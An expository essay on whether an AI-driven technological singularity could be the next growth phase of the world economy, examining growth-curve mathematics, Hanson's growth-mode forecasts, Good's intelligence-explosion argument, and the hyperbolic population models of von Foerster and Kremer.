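# Could a technological singularity be the next S-curve of growth?

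## Growth curves and the meaning of a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history after which technology changes much faster than it did before. Most discussions attribute the break to artificial intelligence. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next, and AI capability would then rise rapidly in a process called an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) traces the word "singularity" to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it as a term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book.

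The question also comes up in economic history. Human population, output and technology have grown over the long run, but not at a constant rate. The economist Robin Hanson models this history as a series of long growth phases, from hunting to farming to industry, each with its own typical growth rate. If he is right and the industrial phase is now levelling off, an intelligence explosion might start the next phase.

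The usual measure for such claims is gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, prefers it to population alone because it reflects population, technology and capital together. For most of history the choice made little difference, since new productive abilities mainly supported more people at near-subsistence incomes, but in the last century or so wealth has risen faster than population.

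### Three growth curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If A is the size of something and k its growth rate, the rule is

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(kt),

where A₀ is the size at the start. The time the quantity takes to double, its doubling time, never changes. A handy approximation is 70 divided by the percentage rate, so growth of 2 per cent a year means a doubling about every 35 years.

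Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows after a midpoint and flattens at a ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets it from the exponential rule by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and dominates later:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which gives A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)).

K is the ceiling. In a population of animals the subtracted term stands for overcrowding.

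Hyperbolic growth speeds up as the quantity gets larger. The simplest version is

dA/dt = kA², which gives A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t).

If a quantity A grows according to dA/dt = kA², its percentage growth rate is kA, which doubles whenever A doubles. Starting from A₀, the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(kA₀) and the denominator approaches zero. Any fixed exponent above 1 also produces infinite growth by a finite date.

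All three curves in the table start at a size of 1, with k set at 2 per cent a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 2.62 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.39 | 6.95 | – |
| 200 | 54.6 | 35.5 | – |
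| 300 | 403 | 80.3 | – |

After ten years the three curves are still close together. The hyperbola first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the endless series of doublings takes exactly 50 years in total. The exponential and the logistic stay close for much longer and are only 6 per cent apart after a century.

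### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

Dividing the logistic rule by A gives the percentage growth rate, k(1 − A/K). The rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has used up. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, growth is down by a tenth, from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent in the example. At 50 per cent it is down by half, and at 90 per cent only a tenth of the original rate remains. Someone who watches yearly additions instead of percentages gets even less warning of the ceiling, because the additions keep growing until the midpoint. In the example, the quantity gains 0.18 a year at 10 and 0.5 a year at 50.

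This makes the height of the ceiling very hard to estimate early on. Suppose the ceiling in the example were 1,000 instead of 100. After a century the curve would stand at 7.34 instead of 6.95, a gap of less than 6 per cent. After two centuries the gap would be an obvious 46 per cent, but by then the curve with the lower ceiling would be more than a third of the way up. In practice the ceiling is even harder to estimate, because k has to be estimated from the same noisy figures.

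Long-run economic data are much too rough to distinguish between the three curves. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor points out that a modeller who writes "data equal curve plus error" without saying anything more about the error can make any curve fit. An S-curve would fit, but so would the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A resemblance between a historical series and one of the three curves is therefore weak evidence unless the model also specifies how large the errors may be and how they behave.

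### The senses of "singularity"

Sandberg (2009) counts nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. They include accelerating change in general, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and progress that becomes infinite at a finite date. Some writers use the word in another sense that is nearly the opposite of the popular image, to mean the midpoint of a logistic curve, where technological change stops accelerating and begins to slow.

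The most important distinction for questions about growth is between the technological singularity and the mathematical one. The technological singularity is the broad idea of a sudden break to much faster change. A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which a formula goes to infinity, as the hyperbola in the table does in year 50. Either can occur without the other. If the world economy moved within a decade from doubling every twenty years to doubling every year, and then kept to the new pace, most people would call that a technological singularity, though the curve would be an ordinary exponential before and after. Conversely, a hyperbola fitted to old population figures has a mathematical singularity, though AI plays no part in it.

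Confusing a mathematical singularity with a technological one has made the technological idea too easy to dismiss. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* discusses the objection that models of explosive growth are absurd because they send output to infinity in finite time. Sandberg answers that theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists treat them as marking the limit of the theory's range. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects output to become infinite; a hyperbola may fit part of the path well and then fail as growth nears some limit. This is a fair defence of using such models, but if a model must fail before its singular date, we cannot tell from the formula alone whether it will fail after a thousandfold rise or after a single doubling.

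Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" by strength. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes the core sense to be an intermediate one, an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made a similar distinction. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

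### Good's argument

The case for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

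Chalmers explains why the argument repeats. If people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than anything people could design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that each machine does what it is capable of doing. Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and deliberate prevention as things that could stop this.

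Good's premises imply that each machine designs a better one, but not how much better. If every machine is 10 per cent more capable than its predecessor, capability compounds without limit. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5 and so on, each machine still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good's reasoning is therefore compatible with both an explosion and a levelling off. Which one happens depends on the returns to research, meaning how much the rate of progress rises as the level already reached rises.

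The premises also don't specify how long each step takes. Chalmers therefore separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years of their designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series is complete after four years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as with the hyperbola in the table, so in theory the technological singularity is also a mathematical one. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop the doublings, but argues that those limits probably lie far above human speed and intelligence.

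### How a growth phase ends

A growth phase can end in two ways. It can saturate, meaning it approaches its ceiling and its growth rate falls towards zero, or something faster can overtake it while it is still growing. Only saturation produces a plateau, a period of decades or centuries with little or no growth in technology or output.

A simple example shows how a new sector can overtake an old one. Suppose an economy has an old sector of 100 units that grows at 2 per cent a year and a new sector of 1 unit that grows at 10 per cent. Total growth starts at about 2.1 per cent and reaches 2.8 per cent after 30 years, a rise that might be mistaken for ordinary variation. The new sector matches the old one in size after 58 years, when total growth is 6 per cent. After a century, total growth is 9.7 per cent, and the old sector is a small part of the economy even though it has grown at 2 per cent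 throughout.

In Hanson's account of economic history, many activities grow much faster than the economy around them, but almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that total growth speeds up to match it. A fast-growing industry by itself is therefore poor evidence of a new growth phase, because such industries usually saturate.

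Overtaking also gives "the next S-curve" a second meaning. In the two-sector example, total output never flattens, but its growth rate climbs from 2 per cent towards 10 along an exact logistic curve. Sandberg makes a similar point about Hanson's model, where the limit within each phase applies to the rise in the growth rate, not to the level of output. Output has stopped growing at the top of an S-curve in output, but it is rising faster than ever at the top of an S-curve in the growth rate.

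### Four possible futures

One possibility is that growth continues as now, which could mean a constant percentage rate or a constant yearly amount. Growth theory usually assumes the first, but Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods for the second in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Starting from 1, productivity that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches 7.4 after a century, while productivity that grows by 0.02 a year reaches only 3. On the second path the percentage rate falls from 2 to 0.67 even though productivity has no ceiling, so a falling percentage rate does not prove that growth is on an S-curve. Steady growth also may not continue. Coefficient Giving argues that 120 years of it are too few to rule out a future increase in the growth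 rate, and they are surely too few to rule out a decrease.

Growth may also level off permanently. Sandberg suggests this could happen if the number of useful facts about nature is finite, because each discovery would make the next one harder to find and knowledge would follow a logistic curve to its limit. He is more sure of the limits on physical resources, which would end exponential growth even if people settled space. The volume that travellers can reach at or below the speed of light grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth is eventually faster than that.

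Growth could also level off after the present phase and restart when some missing ingredient turns up. People living through the early part of such a plateau could not tell it from a permanent one. A stall in AI progress would be a smaller slowdown, lasting years or a few decades while the wider economy kept growing.

The remaining possibility is that a faster phase begins before growth levels off. An intelligence explosion in the near future would fit this case, while one that came after a long plateau would be the restart described in the previous case. Hanson allows that the economy may be nearing fundamental limits that rule out a faster phase. A faster phase also might not last, and Ord expects an intelligence explosion to eventually flatten into a logistic curve of its own.

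## Economic history as a series of faster growth phases

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* is the main attempt to forecast a new growth phase from the old ones. He first wrote it in September 1998 and revised it several times during 2000, changing its forecasts along the way. The May 2000 version sets out the data, models and forecasts in full.

### Two million years in 54 numbers

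In the May 2000 version, Hanson fits curves to 54 estimates of gross world product from two million BC to the end of the twentieth century. Nobody measured world output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad DeLong inferred it from population, using a linear relation between how fast a population grows and how much each person produces. The relation seems to hold when incomes are low. Hanson used DeLong's series and expressed output as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

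For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's population figures, which came from a single forty-year-old source, with two newer ones of about 10,000 people at two million BC and half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. By ten thousand years ago there were about four million people, according to his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list. Growth from 10,000 to four million takes 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. The growth rate for the whole hunting phase is therefore based on about three population figures. The genetic study behind the earliest figure only failed to reject exponential growth over the period, which is much weaker than finding that growth was exponential.

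The series has a different problem in recent centuries, where its growth figures include an adjustment for new kinds of goods. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on commodities that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by a further factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his own words. He also published a series without the adjustment. Hanson used the adjusted series, which DeLong preferred, and in which world output grew 37-fold, or 5.2 doublings, during the twentieth century. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses the unadjusted series and counts only four doublings between 1900 and 1995. So roughly one of the century's five doublings comes from DeLong's adjustment.

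### Adding exponentials together

The simplest of Hanson's models treats world output as a sum of terms that each grow at a constant rate for ever:

Y(t) = A₁e^(k₁t) + A₂e^(k₂t) + A₃e^(k₃t) + A₄e^(k₄t).

The slowest-growing term is the largest at first, and the faster ones overtake it in turn, as in the two-sector economy. Four terms fit visibly better than three, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, and mainly miss fluctuations that last roughly 500 to 1,500 years.

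Hanson identifies three of the four terms in his model as hunting, farming and industry. He found the fourth, which doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, hard to interpret. It seems to be in the model only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of two exponentials allows.

In a later blog post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson attributes the constant growth rate within each phase to two effects that roughly cancel. People try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which slows growth, but a richer world that knows more can pursue new ideas more easily. Evidence from Jones and colleagues that productivity grows by constant amounts, not constant percentages, suggests that the two effects may not cancel, at least within the industrial phase.

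### Phases that replace or complement each other

Hanson's preferred model drops the unexplained fourth term. It combines two phases x and y with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a means that the phases substitute for each other, so the economy switches quickly to whichever is bigger. An a between 0 and 1 means that they complement each other, and the switch is slow. If x grows at the rate gₓ and y at g_y, the growth rate of the combination is

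g = (xᵃgₓ + yᵃg_y) / (xᵃ + yᵃ),

a weighted average in which the weight shifts over time towards the faster phase.

Hanson combined hunting with farming in this way, then added industry to the result. The fit put the parameter *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He finds these values plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better farming technology. With these values, farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, which is less than three farming doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to around 2234, or nearly 70 industrial doubling times.

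| Phase | Doubling time (sum of four) | Dominates from | Doubling time (preferred model) | Dominates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | AD 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | AD 1903 | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Both sets of figures come from the May 2000 version. The two models have eight adjustable numbers each, and the preferred one fits only slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 per cent. Yet their growth rates for an industrial economy differ by more than a factor of two. The sum gives a doubling time of 15 years, close to what Hanson saw around him. The other model gives 6.3 years, which is faster than the world economy had ever grown. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the world was still in the middle of a long, slow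 transition.

### From past phases to the next

To forecast the next phase, Hanson uses how many times faster the economy grew in each past phase than in the one before, and how much it grew in total during each phase. He assumes that each phase's values are new draws from the same distributions, so past values are samples of what the next might be.

He adds an earlier phase from biology. Since about 550 million BC, the largest animal brains have doubled in size about 16 times, or roughly once every 34 million years. He considers this the relevant growth before humans spread, though it isn't growth in output, and it gives him one more sample of each kind.

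In the preferred model, the speed of the next phase can be estimated from past jumps in growth rate. Hunting grew about 150 times as fast as brains had, farming 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, so a next jump matching one of these would give a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively. In the sum-of-four model, the same calculation starts from a doubling time of 15 years and includes two smaller jumps, one into the unnamed phase and one out of it. It gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

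Estimates of the next doubling time therefore range from weeks to years mostly because of how one counts the Industrial Revolution. Treating it as a single jump implies a doubling time of weeks, while treating it as two jumps, with the unnamed phase in between, also allows a doubling time of years. The two models fit the data almost equally well, so the data give little basis for choosing between them.

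One way to estimate when the next phase begins is to measure each phase's length by how many times its own growth term doubles while it dominates. In the preferred model, farming dominated from 4856 BC to 2020, or about 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. If industry also lasts 7.6 doublings, of 6.3 years each, its dominance ends about 47 years after 2020, in 2067. Using hunting's 8.9 doublings instead gives 2075, and using the brain phase's 16 gives 2120.

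The other way is to count how much each phase added to world output beyond what the earlier phases would have produced by themselves. This gives 1976, 1996 and 2072 in the preferred model. The first two dates had already passed when Hanson wrote, because industry had by then added more doublings than either farming or hunting. The sum of four gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. For the last date, industry has to match the brain phase's 16 doublings. It had added at least 6.3 by the end of the twentieth century, and the nearly ten remaining doublings would take about a century and a half at 15 years each.

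Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had already announced a forecast in June 1998, and he kept revising it until at least 2004.

| Version | Next doubling time | When the next phase might begin |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000, sum of four | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| May 2000, preferred model | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072, or by the other count 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
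| December 2000 | "measured in days" | within the next century |
| 2004 essay | 7 to 16 days | within about 70 years |

Hanson grew more cautious about the next growth phase as his projections for it got faster. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced the March 2000 revision as a paper that basically predicted a "singularity" within a century. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change. A later version of that sentence, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see" instead, and in the December abstract Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase.

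The estimated timing also depends on the method. Hanson's first announcement put the switch to fast growth about fifty years away. That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) analyzed the supply of and demand for investment and suggested that historical trends would bring the switch in roughly another century and a half.

### How the forecasts have held up

In May 2000, Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much world output would grow by 2000. The sum of four predicted a 35-fold rise, close to the 37-fold rise in the series. The preferred model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the point at which industry overtakes farming at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3. Hanson concluded that the models are less reliable about timing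 than about growth rates.

The check is encouraging, but it isn't a real forecast, because Hanson already knew how the twentieth century had turned out when he chose the form of the models. In addition, the model he prefers did worse. The years since 2000 are a fairer test, because he could not have known how they would turn out.

In the preferred model, farming and industry have equal weight in 2020, so that year's growth rate is the average of farming's 0.08 per cent and industry's 11 per cent, or about 5.5 per cent. At that rate, output doubles every 12.5 years. The model's doubling time is 27 years in 1900 and 14 years in 2000. Under the model, world output should have grown about 3.6-fold between 2000 and 2024.

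The world economy grew about twofold. In a later blog post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson himself puts the average doubling time at 24 years since 1980 and 20 years since 1961. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* likewise dates the latest full doubling to 1997–2021. Growth has been about half as fast as the preferred model implies, and it has moved away from a 6.3-year doubling time.

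Part of the gap may come from the data. If DeLong's allowance for new goods is spread evenly over two centuries, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth, and the later figures presumably exclude it. Including it would make the doubling time since 1980 about 19 years, still far from 12.5. A later transition date wouldn't close the gap either. If industry overtook farming in 2060 and the other fitted numbers stayed the same, output would still have been doubling about every 16 years in 2020.

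The slowdown is a problem for both models, whatever their parameters. In each, the growth rate is a weighted average of the phases' growth rates, and the weight shifts steadily towards the fastest phase, so the rate can rise but never fall. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the shortest doubling of world output took about 15 years and ended in 1975, and the next took 20. Hanson's models already leave fluctuations of several centuries unexplained, so fifty slower years need not refute them, but this also makes them a poor guide to any particular fifty years.

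The forecast of a very fast next phase would hold even if the doubling time of an industrial economy were 24 years rather than 6.3. Industry would then have grown only 38 times as fast as farming, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about eight months. A jump as large as the one from hunting to farming would cut it to about five weeks. The timing of the next phase is more sensitive to the change. In the 2004 essay, Hanson allowed about seven more industrial doublings before the next phase and expected them to take seventy years. At 24 years each, they would take almost 170.

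### What a handful of transitions can show

Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he himself notes looks remarkably precise, is much less precise than it seems, even if his assumption is entirely correct. If four jumps in the growth rate are independent draws from one distribution, the latest is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size. It falls outside the range of the other three if it ranks first or fourth. So with three past jumps, the next has an even chance of falling outside their range, and nothing limits how far outside. With the two jumps that humans have actually made, the chance is two in three.

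There is also little reason to grant the assumption. *A note on historical economic growth* accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, but finds no strong reason for growth phases to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. Some of the regularity may come from the choice of what to compare. In the 2004 essay, Hanson extends the series back to the expansion of the universe, in which distances between galaxies will double every ten billion years, and notes that each later phase grew 150 to 300 times as fast as the one before it. But the series changes measures along the way, from distances between galaxies to brain mass to human population and output. Being free to choose the quantities and starting dates makes a regular series easier to find.

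One contributor to the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* argues that a model with more adjustable numbers has more ways to be wrong. Any particular set of three exponentials therefore deserves less initial credence than a particular simple curve, even if the two kinds of model are considered equally likely, and it has to fit the data better to make up for that. Another contributor extends Hanson's logic. If the next phase doubles output every few days, the phase after that could arrive within days and double output every few seconds. Unless physical limits stopped it, growth in separate phases would end up at much the same place as a curve with a mathematical singularity. In May 2000, Hanson noted that even a phase with a doubling time of two years would last only forty years if it went through twenty doublings, and he thought it very likely that growth would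 then reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

The best defence of the method is that there is hardly any other evidence to use. Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI* calls the two past transitions the only reference class available for changes of this size. It estimates that the move to farming took about 1,000 years and the move to industry about 200, each less than one doubling time of the previous phase. The growth rate has risen enormously at least twice, which is enough to show that a century or two of fairly steady growth does not prove the present rate is permanent.

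The past transitions are much weaker evidence about the direction of the next change. Hanson's models can only represent accelerations, because each growing exponential stays in the total and a slower one can never overtake it. A permanent slowdown after industry would therefore not appear as a new phase. These transitions show that growth can accelerate, but not that another acceleration is more likely than a slowdown.

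### Whether growth levelled off before farming or industry

If growth flattened before each earlier acceleration, a plateau now could be part of the normal pattern. Whether it did flatten depends on whether one looks at total output or income per person.

Income per person did plateau for an extremely long time. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so world output before then grew mostly because population did. Total output still grew a great deal. In Hanson's preferred model, it doubled 7.6 times during the farming phase, a nearly 200-fold rise.

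With a doubling time of 909 years, the farming economy grew by about 8 per cent per century. The present world economy grows that much in less than three years. If such slow growth counts as a plateau, almost every century of the farming phase was one. A more useful test is whether growth fell below the normal farming rate before industry began.

The rough world figures show no such fall. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in the year 1000 took about 1,000 years. The next took about 600 years and ended around 1570, the one after that took 200 years and ended in 1765, and the following one took 100. Each doubling was shorter than the one before, whereas a long levelling off just before industry should have made one of them longer. But a 600-year doubling can easily hide a flat century or two, and estimates of ancient output are too unreliable to rule that out. Open Philanthropy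 (now Coefficient Giving) notes that other slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. The figures are compatible with slow stretches of this kind but hard to reconcile with a general halt in output growth.

The evidence on the transition to farming is mostly archaeological. Hanson's model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it was near the full farming-era rate about 5,000 years ago, much as it sped up between 1600 and 1900. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* compares this with reports from a scientific meeting. Researchers there described stone-tipped spears from South Africa that were 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artefacts typical of much later sites. Hanson counts these finds in favour of his model, and they do support a gradual build-up.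 But they show what people could make and how they lived. They don't measure output, which could have stagnated for thousands of years while techniques slowly improved. Hanson was also comparing his model with the theory of a sudden creative revolution about 50,000 years ago, so he was not testing for a plateau.

Hanson's models cannot settle the question either, because growth in them never slows. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, one contributor describes a different reading with three S-curves, in which growth slowed during the hunting phase and again during the farming phase until a breakthrough let it surge. The contributor calls this a fairly common narrative but thinks it more likely that growth within each era was irregular, under a rough upper limit. With only two or three population figures for the whole hunting phase, nobody can tell either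 pattern from Hanson's smooth exponential. The case against a plateau is therefore fairly good for total output before industry but weak for total output before farming.

### How a new phase grows inside the old one

In Hanson's account, a new phase can begin before the old one ends. Like the new sector in the two-sector economy, it already grows at close to its later speed while it is too small to affect the total. For example, populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before farming came to dominate around 5000 BC.

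For the industrial phase, he looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years while the economy as a whole grew much more slowly, and he found science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of engineers in the United States every 10. He suggests, "though only weakly", that what was new in the industrial phase was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, whereas earlier advances had spread slowly as seeds and tools moved from place to place. The match between the growth of science and that of industry is loose, and much easier to find in hindsight.

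Hanson also has to explain why each faster phase did not start earlier. His simplest answer is that each phase needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming may have been impossible until enough hunters lived in one place, and industry until there were enough farmers. In a variant, a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new way of growing, so a discovery becomes likely at around a certain scale.

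How much warning people would get depends on how the new phase combines with the old. If the two simply add up, a sector that doubles every two weeks grows from a millionth of the old economy's size to the same size in 20 doublings, or about 40 weeks. If they complement each other as much as farming and industry did in the preferred model, the change is slower. In an example of this case from Hanson's 2004 essay, world growth is 6 per cent in both 2039 and 2040, and rises in 2041 by no more than a normal fluctuation. It then reaches 8 per cent in 2042, 14 in 2043, 50 in 2044, 150 in 2045 and 500 in 2046. One contributor to the forum discussion gives a milder example, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. When it makes up a tenth of the total, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds ten.

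When Finney reposted the essay, he pointed out a tension with Hanson's other work, which had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, and that a single new technology was therefore unlikely to bring about very fast growth quickly. The essay contains at least part of an answer. Machines so far have mostly made human workers more productive, so slow human population growth has still limited the economy. Machines that could do almost everything people do would remove that limit, because their number could grow as fast as the economy needed.

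## Economic history as one accelerating curve that slowed

A rival reading of the same history is that a single feedback loop, rather than a series of separate phases, has driven growth since at least the start of farming. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Each round starts from a larger population than the last, so growth speeds up even though the loop works the same way throughout. On this view, farming and industry are parts of one accelerating curve, and the slower growth of the past half-century reflects a break in the loop.

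### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with animals, whose numbers follow a logistic curve when they compete for food and space. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people were different because they communicate. People can form a coalition against nature, and a larger coalition may be a stronger one. So the growth rate of the human population N might rise with its size:

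(dN/dt)/N = a₀N^(1/k), which gives N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

The modelled population becomes infinite at t₀. A fit to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That value of t₀ falls in mid-November 2026, and the date in the paper's full title is Friday, 13 November 2026. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simplest hyperbola.

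The formula's typical error was about 7 per cent. The paper estimated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It was written at least half in jest, and predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

The formula held up longer than one might expect. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still above its prediction in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday. Population growth had been slowing since 1968, when it peaked at 2.1 per cent a year, according to Coefficient Giving. The formula required only 1.7 per cent at that time, and the lead that population built up in those years took decades to disappear. For early October 2026 the formula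 gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is a little over eight billion.

### Why growth would be proportional to population

The economist Michael Kremer supplied an economic mechanism for the curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lets output Y depend on technology A and on a population p that works a fixed amount of land:

Y = Apᵅ, so income per person is y = Ap^(α−1).

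Since α is less than 1, extra people on the same land lower everyone's income. Kremer then assumes, with Malthus, that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore always returns to ȳ, and technology alone determines how many people there are:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

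He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An idea costs the same to find whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of it doesn't get in the way of anyone else's. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as much progress, and technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = gp,

where g is research productivity per person. The population equation implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

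(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which makes the curve a hyperbola.

Kremer tested this on 37 population growth rates between one million BC and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variation. Much of that fit comes from the modern growth rates, which are by far the largest. When he gave long periods more weight, the share explained fell to 62 per cent, though the slope hardly changed.

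His other test, which doesn't depend on ancient growth rates, compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. If people are the source of ideas, the regions with more land, and hence more people, should have advanced faster while they were apart.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
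| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

By 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had neither and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

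The five regions are a small sample, and they also differ in climate, plants and animals. The sizes of the differences between them fit less well than their order. To reproduce the density of the Old World, Kremer needs a feedback about six times as strong as the one in his population series, and even then he gets 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas instead of 0.36. The comparison supports the idea that larger populations innovate faster, but provides little evidence of how much faster.

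### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once. In his fuller version, the adjustment takes time because families can only grow so fast. As technology accelerates, it eventually improves faster than population can grow, and people become richer as well as more numerous.

Higher incomes make population grow faster up to a point, then slow its growth. Kremer lists several possible reasons for the reversal, including that parents' time becomes more valuable, that children spend longer in education and that women's wages rise relative to men's. So the progress that drives the acceleration also undermines it once incomes pass the turning point, even without a famine or shortage of resources.

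World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", some mix of laws and taxes that would cut family size to just above two children. Fertility has come close to their target, and if Kremer is right, rising incomes caused much of the decline.

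Extra output still paid for laboratories and universities after this, but it no longer produced extra people. What that does to technology depends on whether past discoveries make new ones easier. Kremer borrows a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = gp^ψA^φ.

When φ is 1, the growth rate of technology depends on the size of the population, so a large but constant population can sustain fast progress. When φ is below 1, each percentage gain is harder than the last, and technology settles at a growth rate of ψn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of population. In that case, if population stops growing, technology eventually does too. Kremer's illustrative values of ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 make technology grow twice as fast as population. The decades after the Second World War suggest that φ is below 1, since population grew rapidly while productivity growth held steady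 or fell.

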